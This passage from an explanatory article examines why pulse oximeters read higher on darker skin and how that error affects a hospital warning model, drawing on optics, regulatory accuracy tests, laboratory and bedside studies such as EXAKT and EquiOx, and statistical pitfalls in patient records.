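The explanation with the best experimental support is that commercial oximeters use LEDs, whose light typically spreads over more than 20 nanometres, and melanin absorbs the shorter wavelengths more strongly. The average wavelength of the red light is therefore slightly longer after it passes through dark skin. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less at those longer wavelengths, so the red dip shrinks and $R$ falls. Because the formula subtracts $R$, the SpO2 reading rises.

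An LED that emits half its light at 650 nm and half at 670 nm illustrates the effect in exaggerated form. In a patient with low oxygen, each pulse dims the 650 nm light by 1.2% and the 670 nm light by 0.8%, so the combined red dip is 1.0%. If the infrared dip is also 1.0%, $R$ is 1 and the reading is 85%. If the patient's skin has melanin that lets through 40% of the 650 nm light and 60% of the 670 nm light, the red dip becomes 0.4 × 1.2% + 0.6 × 0.8% = 0.96%, and the reading rises to 86% although the blood is the same. The error nearly vanishes when the blood is full of oxygen, because oxygenated haemoglobin absorbs about equally across this range, so the overestimate is largest in the patients with the least oxygen.

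In *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025), Pologe, You and colleagues reproduced the shift with nail polish. They pumped human blood through artificial fingers and put a glass slide in the light path. The slide was either clear or coated with a polish that, like melanin, blocks short wavelengths more than long ones. At low saturations, an LED oximeter read higher through the coated slide than through the clear one. A prototype with lasers, whose light is much closer to a single wavelength than an LED's, gave the same readings through both.

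They then tried the prototype and two LED oximeters on nine volunteers with dark skin and nine with light skin. One LED device, made by Medtronic, read an average of 3.25 points above the blood value in the dark-skinned volunteers and 1.03 points above it in the light-skinned volunteers. The laser prototype's average errors were 0.26 and −0.01 points, respectively. Four of the five authors worked for the company that owns the prototype. The devices differ in more than their light sources, so the volunteers' results can't establish that the LED caused the disparity. The polish test is better evidence of the LED's effect because it compares each device with itself.

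People outside that company have also found support for this. Blaney and Fantini (2026), in *Broad-linewidth sources result in a skin-tone bias in noninvasive optical measurement*, simulated lasers and LEDs. One calibration curve was right for every level of melanin with lasers, but with LEDs the right curve depended on melanin, and the error grew with the width of the LED's spectrum. They also describe an experiment by Bierman, Benner and Rea on 31 people, in which $R$ differed between broad and single-wavelength light, and the size of the difference depended on the amount of melanin.

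The LED's spectrum may not be the only reason skin tone affects the reading. *Peripheral oxygen saturation measurement across diverse skin tones* reports simulations in which the finger's shape also matters. In a cylindrical finger, melanin reduced the red dip by proportionally more than the red average, so its effect did not cancel and the reading came out too high. Its effect did cancel in a flat slab of tissue. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* compared readings from a dark and a light patch of skin on the same pig as its oxygen was lowered from 100% to about 70%. The red signal responded less to the fall under the dark skin. Because both patches received the same arterial blood, this is good evidence that pigment affects the reading, but the result is consistent with either explanation.

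Melanin also reduces the light that reaches the detector, so noise makes up more of the signal. According to Benner and colleagues, melanin's uneven distribution adds further variation, because a small movement of the probe changes how much melanin the light passes through. Blaney and Fantini point out that switching to lasers would not fix a dim signal.

Poor blood flow to the finger weakens the pulse. *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* matched 9,763 readings from two hospital oximeters with blood measurements in 146 healthy volunteers. Pologe and colleagues summarise the result as higher readings on darker skin, with low flow apparently increasing the error. The FDA, citing work at the University of California, San Francisco, goes further, describing the disparity as arising when the infrared dip is small, for example below 1%. But Pologe and colleagues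 analysed only readings with a dip above 1%, and their LED devices still read higher on dark skin, so low flow probably aggravates the error without being necessary for it.

### What the calibration sample can and cannot explain

A shortage of dark-skinned people in the maker's calibration sample explains only part of the disparity, though many accounts, including the one by da Silva and colleagues, blame it. Suppose that at a true saturation of 85%, light skin gives an $R$ of 1.00 and dark skin gives 0.92. With $C_2$ at 25, the readings will differ by 2 percentage points. The maker can only choose where within that gap the error is zero. If it sets $C_1$ so that the average error in its sample is zero, the errors are as follows.

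| Dark-skinned share of sample | Error on light skin | Error on dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +2.0 |
| 15% | −0.3 | +1.7 |
| 50% | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| 100% | −2.0 | 0 |

Benner and colleagues, who put the usual share of light-skinned volunteers at about 85%, also argue that a different mix of volunteers changes who gets the inaccurate readings. That matters because a reading that is too high hides danger, while one that is too low mostly causes extra checks. But the gap comes from the optics, and with a single calibration curve for everyone, it remains whichever volunteers are chosen.

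Skin tone also has a modest effect on any one person's reading. Blaney, Frias and colleagues (2024), in *Dual-ratio approach to pulse oximetry and the effect of skin tone*, found that melanin changed the result by about 1 point, both in simulation and in people. Uneven pulsation within the finger changed it by about 10 points in simulation. An average difference between groups can easily go unnoticed among individual errors of that size, particularly if the accuracy test combines the two.

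### How one accuracy score merges offset and noise

Regulators use such a test. The accuracy root mean square, or ARMS, is the square root of the average squared difference between reading and blood value:

$$A_{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\textstyle\sum (\text{SpO}_2-\text{SaO}_2)^2} = \sqrt{\text{offset}^2 + \text{noise}^2}.$$

An oximeter that always reads 3 points high has an ARMS of 3, and so does one with no offset but random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The FDA's 2013 guidance recommends an ARMS below 3 points for finger clips. At that limit, about 68% of readings fall within 3 points of the blood value if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero.

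Suppose an oximeter has noise of 2 points for everyone, no offset on light skin and an offset of +3 points on dark skin. Its ARMS is 2.0 for the light-skinned group and 3.6 for the dark-skinned group. If 15% of the volunteers in a test sample have dark skin, the overall ARMS is √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 13), or 2.3, and the device passes comfortably. If half the sample had dark skin, the figure would be 2.9 and the device would still pass.

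If someone's true arterial saturation is 87%, the device would show 92% or more in about 0.6% of readings on light skin and 16% on dark skin. These readings are cases of occult hypoxemia, defined here as an arterial saturation below 88% with an SpO2 of at least 92%.

For example, the Medtronic oximeter that Pologe and colleagues tested had an ARMS of 2.33 on light skin, 3.96 on dark skin and 3.24 overall, which is above the limit. Weighting the same results to a sample with 15% dark-skinned people lowers the overall figure to 2.64, which is below the limit.

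That share follows from the 2013 guidance, which recommends at least ten volunteers and 200 pairs of measurements, with at least two darkly pigmented people or 15% of the sample, whichever is larger. In the smallest acceptable study, the evidence about dark skin therefore comes from two people. Taking dozens of readings from each adds less information than it seems to, because one person's errors tend to be similar.

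### Measuring pigment, and why race is a poor substitute

The most objective common measure of skin tone comes from a spectrophotometer, which shines light on the skin and records how much returns at each wavelength. Software converts this into lightness, $L^*$, and a blue-to-yellow value, $b^*$. The individual typology angle combines them:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\!\left(\frac{L^*-50}{b^*}\right) \text{ in degrees.}$$

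Lower angles mean darker skin. At a $b^*$ of 15, skin with a lightness of 65 has an angle of 45°, and skin with a lightness of 35 has an angle of −45°.

The Monk Skin Tone scale, on which an observer picks the closest match from ten printed shades, is cheaper than measuring skin colour with an instrument. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) advises using at least two observers for visual scales and three repeated readings for instruments, because lighting affects perceived colour and surroundings can affect the devices. The older Fitzpatrick scale sorts people by how readily they burn or tan, and agrees poorly with measured colour. In *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia*, observers using the Fitzpatrick scale often classed people as darkly pigmented when their individual typology angle, which is calculated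 from measured colour, was outside the dark range.

The site of measurement also matters. Pologe and colleagues note that in dark-skinned people the finger is often much darker just behind the base of the nail than beyond it. Two sensors on the same hand may therefore send light through different amounts of melanin, and measuring skin tone on the forehead or arm would not detect this difference.

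Race is a much cruder guide. The American College of Cardiology (2025) describes a group of hospital patients in which 21% were listed as Black in their records and 14% were darkly pigmented according to a spectrophotometer. At least a third of the Black patients therefore did not have dark skin by that measure. If an oximeter read 3 points higher on dark skin and was accurate on everyone else, the average gap between these Black patients and the rest would be at most 2 points.

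Race is still useful for tracing a disparity, because the labels may depend on how doctors perceive a patient's race, while the oximeter's light is affected only by what is in the finger. An auditor with data on both race and skin tone can compare patients within one racial group, where an optical fault should produce larger errors in those with darker skin. A gap in outcomes that follows skin tone is weaker evidence of an optical fault, because people may also discriminate by skin tone.

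### Thirty-four oximeters in the laboratory

Researchers usually test an oximeter with a controlled desaturation study. A healthy volunteer with a catheter in an artery breathes a low-oxygen gas mixture until their oxygen saturation settles at a chosen level. In the routine described in OpenCriticalCare's *Oxygen FAQ*, staff wait 30 to 60 seconds, draw blood, wait another 30 seconds and draw again. They compare each sample with the oximeter's reading at that moment, then move to the next saturation level.

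This design avoids the long gaps between reading and blood sample that complicate patient records. But it also leaves out much of what makes hospital readings difficult, because the volunteers are healthy and staff may warm their hands to improve blood flow.

Hughes, Chen and colleagues used the method on 34 oximeters in *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025; published in *Anesthesia and Analgesia* in 2026). They tested each device at saturations from 70% to 100% on at least 24 healthy adults, aiming for at least a quarter with dark skin, and recorded both the Monk shade and the typology angle. Eleven of the oximeters had a more positive offset on dark fingers than on light ones. ICCN's critical-care newsletter *We have been auditing the wrong layer* (2026) gives the median difference as 1.42 points, with the middle half of values between 1.35 and 1.90.

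How many devices passed depended heavily on the rule, even with the sample size held at 24.

| Standard | Devices passing, of 34 |
|---|---|
| International standard (ISO), 2017: ARMS up to 4 points | 28 |
| FDA guidance, 2013: ARMS up to 3 points | 22 |
| Anticipated ISO rule: ARMS plus a limit on the skin-tone difference | 21 |
| Anticipated FDA rule | 1 |

Hughes and colleagues also simulated the tests with different selections of volunteers. Eighteen of the oximeters could pass or fail depending on who was in the sample, so a pass is weak evidence of how those devices will perform on the next patient.

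The other 23 oximeters may also have the fault. Suppose each volunteer's readings have a personal offset, and the standard deviation of these offsets is 1.5 points. A comparison of six dark-skinned with six light-skinned people would then have a margin of error of about 1.7 points, enough to hide a real difference of 1.4. This may help explain why Hughes and colleagues detected an error that depends on melanin in only a third of devices, although Benner and colleagues hold that no LED oximeter can avoid one. Some errors may have been too small to detect. LEDs also differ in spectral width, and in the simulations by Blaney and Fantini a narrower spectrum produced a smaller error.

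Other laboratory results suggest real differences between devices. *Assessment of skin pigmentation-related bias in pulse oximetry readings among adults* pools nine studies of a single device, with more than 10,000 data points. The only statistically significant difference in offset between dark and light skin was 0.28 points, at saturations of 70% to 80%. By contrast, nine of the eleven models in *The performance of 11 fingertip pulse oximeters during hypoxemia* performed worse in the darkest-skinned volunteers than in the lightest. The trial by Pologe and colleagues allows the most direct comparison, because its volunteers wore both LED oximeters at the same time. The gap between dark and light skin was 2.2 points on the Medtronic device and 0.8 on the Masimo device.

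### Knowing which device produced the data

An auditor therefore cannot apply an error measured on one oximeter to another. If half of a hospital's readings from dark-skinned patients come from a device that reads 3 points high on dark skin, and half from one that is accurate for everyone, the average error for these patients is 1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 from all their readings would leave the faulty device reading 1.5 points high and make the accurate one read 1.5 points low.

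To avoid this, the auditor needs the oximeter model behind each reading, and preferably the type of sensor and where on the body it sat. Hospitals may struggle to supply even the model. The ICCN article reports that in most hospitals known to its author, no single person could name both the oximeters on the wards and the algorithms that use their readings. Public documents on an oximeter model often contain little about skin tone. In an analysis of FDA clearance summaries reported by Sleep Review, only 25% of those since 2016 contained any of 17 terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour.

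If a hospital knows which oximeters each ward uses, it can compare the warning model's errors across brands. If the model misses more dark-skinned patients on wards with one brand than on wards with another, the oximeter is more likely to be a source of the disparity. The wards must have similar patients and similar intensive care practices, however, because a surgical ward and a lung ward could differ just as much with identical oximeters. Moving a few devices between wards and repeating the comparison would be a better test.

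## What patient data show about the instrument, and how they can mislead

When a doctor orders an arterial blood test for a patient who is wearing an oximeter, the hospital gets two measurements of the same oxygen level. Large databases hold tens of thousands of these pairs. Unlike studies of healthy volunteers, they cover sick patients and the oximeters that wards use. But hospitals didn't collect the pairs to test oximeters. The two measurements may be minutes apart, doctors choose who has the blood test, and the records usually list a patient's race but not their skin tone.

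### The threefold difference

Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known comparison in 2020, as a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them, using one set of pairs from adults receiving oxygen at their own hospital and another from intensive care patients at 178 hospitals. Among readings of 92% to 96%, occult hypoxemia, which they defined as an arterial saturation below 88%, was about three times as common in Black patients as in White patients. Adjusting for age, sex and circulation barely changed the Michigan figures. In Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025), the intensive care physician Carolyn Hendrickson says the letter led to more research in two years than in the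 previous two decades.

Most hospital patients are not in intensive care, so *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* (Valbuena, Seelye and colleagues, 2022) looked at general wards in US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. It counted oximeter readings of 92% or more as reassuring and kept the same 88% limit for oxygen saturation measured in the blood.

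| Patients | Readings included | Occult hypoxemia, Black patients | Occult hypoxemia, White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan inpatients on oxygen, 2020 | 92–96% | 11.7% (88 of 749) | 3.6% (99 of 2,778) | 3.3 |
| Intensive care, 178 hospitals, 2014–15 | 92–96% | 17.0% (160 of 939) | 6.2% (546 of 8,795) | 2.7 |
| Veterans on general wards, 2013–19 | 92–100% | 19.6% (1,144 of 5,852) | 15.6% (2,823 of 18,157) | 1.3 |

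The veterans' ratio is low mainly because the rate among White veterans is so high, at nearly one in six. Oximeter error alone is unlikely to explain that rate. The noise alone in White veterans' pairs was 6.6 points, more than twice the FDA's ARMS limit of 3. A clinician may have charted a reading from a different moment, or someone may have labelled venous blood as arterial. Valbuena and colleagues dropped saturations below 70% partly to exclude venous samples, but venous saturation can exceed 70%. The effect on the racial comparison depends on whether these extra errors affect both groups equally.

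### Starting from the reading

All three comparisons measure how many patients with acceptable-looking readings had low oxygen in their blood. A nurse who sees only the reading needs to know this, but it is a poor test of the instrument because the result also depends on how common low oxygen is in each group.

Suppose an oximeter works equally well for everyone. A third of its readings are correct, a third are 3 points too high and a third are 3 points too low. Each group has 300 patients, but group $b$ is sicker.

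| True saturation | Group $a$: patients | Group $a$: reading 93% | Group $b$: patients | Group $b$: reading 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 20 | 120 | 40 |
| 93% | 120 | 40 | 120 | 40 |
| 96% | 120 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

The oximeter has no offset in either group, but among patients with a reading of 93%, the true average is 93.6% in group $a$ and 92.4% in group $b$. It therefore seems to read 0.6 points low in group $a$ and 0.6 points high in group $b$. It also seems to miss a saturation of 90% twice as often in group $b$, in 40 of 100 patients compared with 20 of 100 in group $a$. This is regression to the mean. When patients are selected by their reading, their average true value lies closer to their group's average than the reading does.

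The illusion disappears if the auditor selects patients by their blood value. In each group, the instrument reads 93% for a third of the patients whose true saturation is 90%. The illusion also disappears if the auditor averages the errors over all pairs.

Valbuena and colleagues also report the average error across the whole range of readings. The oximeters read an average of 4.0 points above the blood value in Black patients and 2.3 points above it in White patients. Median arterial saturation was almost identical, at 94.3% in Black patients and 94.0% in White patients, but the median oximeter reading was 97% in Black patients and 95% in White patients. If Black patients had merely been sicker, their readings should have been lower. This is better evidence of an instrument error than the rates of occult hypoxemia, although those rates attracted most of the attention. It isn't perfect, because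 oximeters tend to read too high when oxygen is low, and Black veterans had slightly more low values.

### Minutes that the chart leaves out

Oxygen levels can change quickly, particularly during treatment. Suppose a patient's saturation falls to 85% and a nurse draws blood. The team turns up the oxygen, and eight minutes later someone charts an oximeter reading of 94%. Paired together, the blood result and the charted reading look like occult hypoxemia, even though the oximeter was right at both moments. If one group's patients are less stable, or staff chart their readings later, the oximeter will seem less accurate for that group.

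Valbuena and colleagues checked whether the delay between paired readings explained the gap in occult hypoxemia between Black and White veterans. A gap due to delay should shrink as the readings get closer together, but the adjusted gap was 4.0 percentage points for pairs up to ten minutes apart, 3.7 for pairs up to five minutes apart and 4.6 for pairs up to two minutes apart.

That check relies on the charted times, which are inexact. *Retrospective O2 analysis*, posted online, compares them with times that researchers noted at the bedside in a San Francisco hospital. The charted time of a blood draw was off by an average of 3.5 minutes, so some "two-minute" pairs in any database are probably much further apart. But these errors had only a tiny effect on the racial comparison.

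| | Average error, observed at the bedside | Average error, from the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | −0.81 | 0.00 |
| White patients | −1.88 | −1.04 |
| Gap | 1.07 | 1.04 |

Using the chart raised the apparent error by about 0.8 points in both groups and did not change the gap between them. An auditor using these charts would therefore get the oximeter's offset wrong but the difference between groups about right. However, the comparison covers averages at one hospital, and occult hypoxemia depends on the rarer large errors.

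In the veterans' records, some patients had two blood tests on the same day, each with a matching oximeter reading. Among White patients whose second reading was 92%, the chance of occult hypoxemia was 32% if their first reading was in the third with the largest overestimates, and about 3% if it was in the third with the smallest. An error that repeats within a day is more likely to come from the patient or the device than from one badly timed entry, although an unstable patient could produce two bad pairs. A good first pair was less reassuring for Black patients. Among patients without occult hypoxemia in the first pair, 6.5% of Black patients and 2.5% of White patients had it in the second.

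### Who gets a blood test

Arterial samples are painful to take and rare on general wards. The veterans' hospitals took 1.7 per 1,000 monitored patient days from White patients and 1.5 from Black patients. If doctors order them when they distrust a reading, bad readings will be far more common in the records than on the wards. That would inflate the measured rate of occult hypoxemia in both groups. Valbuena and colleagues estimated 573,000 excess undetected episodes in Black veterans by applying the rates in tested patients to everyone's readings, so this figure is much less reliable than the comparison it is based on.

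Valbuena and colleagues think selective testing is unlikely to also create the gap between groups. Doctors would have to be better at spotting hidden hypoxemia in Black patients while testing them less often, and the researchers knew of no data to support that.

It can also happen more simply, however. Suppose that in each group, 200 patients have normal readings but look unwell. Half are struggling to breathe, and 20 of those have low oxygen. The other half are only tired, and 4 of them have low oxygen. If doctors test all 200 patients in group $a$, they find low oxygen in 12%. If they test only the patients struggling to breathe in group $b$, they find it in 20%. Doctors can produce this gap without any special skill with group $b$, just by setting a higher bar for ordering the test.

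The testing rates put a rough limit on this effect. Black veterans had about 11% fewer tests per monitored day. If all the missing tests would have found nothing wrong, leaving them out would raise a rate of 15.6% to 17.6%. A higher bar for testing could therefore explain at most about half of the 4-point gap among veterans, provided the groups were otherwise alike. In Michigan, the same mechanism could have tripled the rate only if testing had differed enormously between the groups.

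### A dispute over the word "bias"

*Pulse oximetry, racial bias and statistical bias* (Tobin and Jubran, 2022) treats the racial gap as real, although its title could suggest that the gap is a statistical artefact. The two physicians had reported in 1990 that oximeters were less accurate in Black patients, and in 2022 they complained that no manufacturer they knew of had acted on the finding. They object to the phrase "bias and precision", the usual statistical names for offset and noise, because it suggests that "inanimate objects are capable of racial prejudice", and they prefer "mean and standard deviation".

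Subtracting a constant from an oximeter's readings would not remove the racial disparity, because the errors differ in spread as well as in average. In the 1990 data, the mean and the standard deviation of the error were each about 2 points in White patients and above 3 points in Black patients. Subtracting a constant removes the difference in means but leaves the difference in standard deviations. Reporting the two separately makes this clear, whereas readers who see both described as "bias" may think a constant correction is enough. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) rejects such a correction for the same reason.

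The Michigan data provide some support for this. The AUC for detecting an arterial saturation below 88% was 0.84 in Black patients and 0.89 in White patients. The AUC depends only on how the readings rank patients, so if an oximeter read exactly 3 points too high for everyone in a group, correcting that error would not change the group's AUC. A fixed offset therefore cannot explain the difference, which might come from greater noise, an offset that grows as oxygen falls, or a different mix of patients.

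Other patient records differ on whether pulse oximeter errors vary more in Black patients than in White patients. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a large study of surgical patients in which the standard deviation of the error was 9.1 points in Black patients and 6.3 in White patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the standard deviation was 5.0 points in both groups, and only the average error differed (4.3 points in Black children, 3.5 in White children).

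Tobin and Jubran are less convincing about the cause. They cite black nail varnish as evidence that pigment is responsible, but they also say the varnish makes oximeters read too low, which is the opposite of the error that hides hypoxemia in dark skin. The replies to their letters did not dispute the racial difference. In response to another of the letters, *Inaccuracy of pulse oximetry in darker-skinned patients is unchanged across 32 years*, Crooks, West and colleagues (2022) agreed that their data extended work Tobin and Jubran had helped to establish.

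### A hospital that found no important difference

The main evidence on the other side comes from *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race* (Marlar, Knabe and colleagues, 2024), which examined 4,030 pairs from 579 patients at a California hospital. The patients had earlier joined trials of monitoring equipment, where staff graded their skin on the Massey-Martin scale, a set of drawings of hands in different shades, so the researchers did not have to rely on race. Patients who called themselves Black had grades from 1 to 9, and those who called themselves White had grades from 1 to 6.

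They selected pairs by blood oxygen pressure rather than by the reading, which avoids the problem described above. They concluded that neither skin grade nor being Black rather than White made a clinically significant difference.

Marlar and colleagues found that the oximeter read an average of 0.55 points too high in Black patients and 0.17 points too low in White patients, a gap of 0.7 points. Between skin grades 2 and 6, the gap was about 0.85 points and statistically significant. The researchers dismissed such differences because these fell within the monitor's expected accuracy, but that accuracy describes the errors of individual readings. A shift in the average can be much smaller than those errors and still change how many cases the oximeter misses.

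The data could not directly settle the question of missed cases, because only 20 pairs (0.5%) showed occult hypoxemia, defined as a reading above 91% with an arterial saturation below 88%. Black patients supplied 303 pairs, in which one would expect one or two cases at the overall rate and four or five at three times that rate. That difference is too small to detect reliably. Nine-tenths of the measurements came from people with skin grades of 1 to 4. All the readings came from Masimo's technology, and Masimo had sponsored the trials that supplied the patients. The result may well be right for that device, but it is weak evidence about oximeters in general.

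### Standing at the bedside

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by planning the comparison in advance. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study, recommends following critically ill patients, naming the device and sensor, measuring skin pigment objectively, and recording the reading at the moment of the blood draw.

EquiOx, a study at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, covered 631 intensive care patients and 1,760 simultaneous pairs of oximeter and blood readings, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment* (2025). Staff watched the oximeter during each blood draw and measured skin pigment with both a spectrophotometer and the Monk scale.

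The median reading was 1.7 points too low. The underestimate was smaller in people with darker skin, with an adjusted difference of 0.5 points between dark and light skin. Hendrickson, who led the study, explained in the Healio article that dark-skinned patients therefore had less protection against missed hypoxemia. One reading in five was too high, and this happened more often in patients with dark skin, according to American College of Cardiology coverage of the study.

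This result looks milder than the Michigan one, perhaps because few of the patients had low oxygen. Hendrickson, Bickler and colleagues had set out to study "critically ill hypoxemic patients", according to their slides for the FDA, *Prospective Clinical Study of Pulse Oximeter Errors in Hospitalized Patients*, but the median saturation was 98%. Hendrickson suspects that the differences grow at lower saturations. The way melanin shifts an LED's colour gives a reason to expect this, but EquiOx had too few low values to show it.

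EquiOx also found an adjusted difference of 1 point between Black and White patients, twice the difference between patients with dark and light skin. If pigment alone explained the error, race should have shown the smaller difference, because it is a cruder measure of pigment. Asian patients also differed from White patients by 1 point. Race may be associated with something else that affects the reading. Overestimates were more common in patients with diabetes, high blood pressure, diseased arteries or poor blood flow to the finger, and some of these conditions are more common in some racial groups than in others. Among the veterans, 32% of Black patients' records listed kidney disease, compared with 24% of White patients', and there was a smaller difference in diabetes. Different statistical adjustments could also account for the mismatch. The EquiOx results come from a conference presentation,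 so there is little information for checking these explanations.

EXAKT, an English study, is larger and has more of the low values that matter. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, tested five fingertip models that the National Health Service had supplied to Covid patients for use at home. They recruited 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units and deliberately included many with darker skin. For each routine blood sample, staff put two of the oximeters on the same hand, waited for the readings to settle, wrote them down and immediately took the sample. This yielded 11,018 pairs.

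The design addresses each of the earlier objections. The patients already had arterial catheters and gave blood routinely, so no test was ordered in response to a suspicious study oximeter reading. Doctors did not use the study readings for treatment. The delay between reading and sample was short, and a spectrophotometer measured the skin color of every patient's hand. The main results compare people at the same arterial saturation rather than the same oximeter reading.

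All five oximeter models gave higher readings on darker skin. Readings for a typical dark skin tone in the study (an individual typology angle of −44°) were 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than for a typical light one (46°), depending on the model. All five read too low at high saturations, where the upward shift made them more accurate, and too high at low saturations, where it made them less accurate. Imperfections in the blood measurement could explain part of this saturation-dependent error, but they would not readily explain why readings were higher on darker skin at the same blood value.

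### How one point can hide many patients

The English scheme told home patients to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or below. Martin and colleagues therefore asked how often the oximeters showed more than 94% when the arterial saturation was 92% or less. Across the five oximeter models, the share of such cases missed ranged from 1.2% to 26.9% for light skin and from 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin. Depending on the model, people with dark skin were 2.3 to 7.1 times as likely to have their low oxygen missed.

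A difference of around one point can do this because a missed case requires an unusually large error, and a small shift makes such errors much more common. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of a reading above 94% is

$$P(X > 94) = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{94-z-b}{s}\right),$$

where $z$ is the true saturation, $b$ the offset, $s$ the noise, and $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Take a patient with a true saturation of 91% and an oximeter with a noise of 1.5 points. With no offset, the reading has to be more than 3 points too high to miss the case, which is two standard deviations. An offset of 1.5 points cuts that to one standard deviation.

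| Oximeter | Missed, light skin | Missed, dark skin (readings 1.5 points higher) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate on light skin | 2.3% | 15.9% | 14 points | 7.0 |
| Reads 2 points high on light skin | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.5 |

The same shift produces very different disparities in the two devices. The accurate device has the higher ratio, while the inaccurate one misses far more people and has the larger difference in percentage points. EXAKT includes a real example of the second kind, a model that missed 62.2% of cases on dark skin and 26.9% on light skin. It had the largest difference of the five models but the lowest ratio. A buyer who looked only at ratios would prefer it to a device that misses far fewer people of every skin tone.

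False alarms, by contrast, are more common on light skin. With a true saturation of 96%, the accurate oximeter in the example would show 94% or less in 9% of readings on light skin and only 1% on dark skin. Martin and colleagues found this pattern too, and they warn against the "simplistic view" that oximeters work worse on darker skin. But in their data the AUC also tended to fall as skin became darker, so the difference was not only a trade-off between missed cases and false alarms.

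In EXAKT, the ARMS barely reflected any of this. Noise dominated it, and it showed no consistent pattern across skin tones. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 adds a separate limit on differences by skin tone. But Martin and colleagues calculate that, in the range they studied, this limit would allow a difference of 1.5 points across 100° of typology angle, which is as large as the worst shift they measured. They suggest that stricter criteria may be necessary.

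### What the evidence leaves open

The direction of the error is now well established for several oximeter models. At the same arterial saturation, they read higher on darker skin, and this holds when researchers take the oximeter and arterial readings together and measure skin tone. Selective testing, delays and regression to the mean can distort the figures from hospital records, but they can't account for EXAKT's results.

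The size of the error in hospital-grade devices is much less certain, particularly at very low saturations. EXAKT did not test the oximeters attached to bedside monitors. Only 95 of its 5,656 blood samples had a saturation below 88%, so its estimates of occult hypoxemia, the outcome that made the Michigan letter famous, were imprecise. Smaller prospective studies conflict. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 12 patients in which a critical care oximeter read considerably too high on dark skin. *Masimo pulse oximetry found accurate across all skin tones* (Shryock, 2025) reports a study announced by the manufacturer that found no occult hypoxemia in 50 patients. With no cases among 50 people, the true share could still be as high as 6%. Two larger studies, of about 400 patients each, also disagreed about whether skin tone mattered, and both assessed skin tone by eye or by another subjective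 method.

These measurements also do not show how much harm the error does. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a meta-analysis, finds that occult hypoxemia is probably more common in Black patients, but that there is too little evidence for firm conclusions about disparities in its clinical effects.

A hospital that suspects its oximeters of distorting a warning model needs to measure its own devices' error near the saturations at which the model's output changes. It could follow the EXAKT procedure using ward oximeters in its intensive care unit, where patients already have routine arterial samples. About 16% of EXAKT's samples had a saturation of 92% or less. At that rate, the hospital would need about 1,250 samples to obtain 200 low ones, and more if few of its patients had dark skin.

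## Changing the instrument while holding the model fixed

A swap experiment measures how oximeter error affects a hospital's warning model. The auditor runs the model on the oximeter readings, then on more trustworthy readings from the same patients, and keeps everything else the same. Knowing the oximeters' exact error would not tell the hospital how many patients the model misses because of it, since the model also uses other inputs and learned from readings that already contained the error.

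The invented hospital's model had a recall of 60% in the larger group and 45% in the smaller one. Suppose that using blood values in place of oximeter readings raises these figures to 61% and 52%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 9, so the oximeter accounts for 6 points of it. With $R$ for recall, $a$ for the larger group and $b$ for the smaller, the instrument's contribution is

$$(R_a - R_b)_{\text{oximeter}} - (R_a - R_b)_{\text{blood}}.$$

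The other 9 points must come from something else, such as the labels, the training, another instrument or a real difference between the patients.

### What a model can learn to correct

A model that can tell the groups apart can learn to correct a constant offset. For example, if the oximeter reads exactly 3 points high in group $b$, the model can raise the alarm below 93 in group $b$ and below 90 in group $a$, making no more mistakes than it would with perfect readings.

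Noise is a harder problem. If a reading of 93 sometimes means 90 and sometimes 96, no choice of threshold will separate the two kinds of patient. In a straight-line fit, noise in the input flattens the slope, an effect that statisticians call attenuation:

$$\hat\beta = \beta \times \frac{\operatorname{var}(Z)}{\operatorname{var}(Z)+\operatorname{var}(e)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the slope for the true value $Z$, $e$ is the instrument's random error, and $\hat\beta$ is the slope the model learns. If true saturations have a standard deviation of 4 points, their variance is 16. Error with a standard deviation of 2 points has a variance of 4, so $\hat\beta$ is 16/20, or 80%, of $\beta$. If the error has a standard deviation of 3 points, $\hat\beta$ is 16/25, or 64%, of $\beta$.

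Suppose the average saturation is 94% and each point below it adds 2 percentage points of risk. A patient whose true saturation is 86% then has 16 points of extra risk, but with noise of 3 points in the readings, the model adds only about 10 on average. This happens even when training works correctly, because an unusually low reading is often partly the result of an error that pushed it down, and the best prediction discounts it.

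If the noise is 2 points in group $a$ and 3 in group $b$, a model that takes the group as an input can use the right slope for each, but its estimates will still be less precise for group $b$. Assuming normal distributions, the standard deviation of a patient's true saturation, given the reading, is 1.8 points in group $a$ and 2.4 in group $b$.

The formula assumes that the error does not depend on the true value. The oximeters in EXAKT violated this assumption, reading too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. A model can learn to expand this compressed scale, but doing so also amplifies the noise.

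### Equal noise, unequal errors

An instrument can be equally accurate for everyone and still cause a disparity. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove this for linear regression under conditions that ought to favour equal treatment. They assume that the outcome depends on the true value in the same way in both groups, the labels are correct, the training data are unlimited, and everyone's measurement has the same amount of noise.

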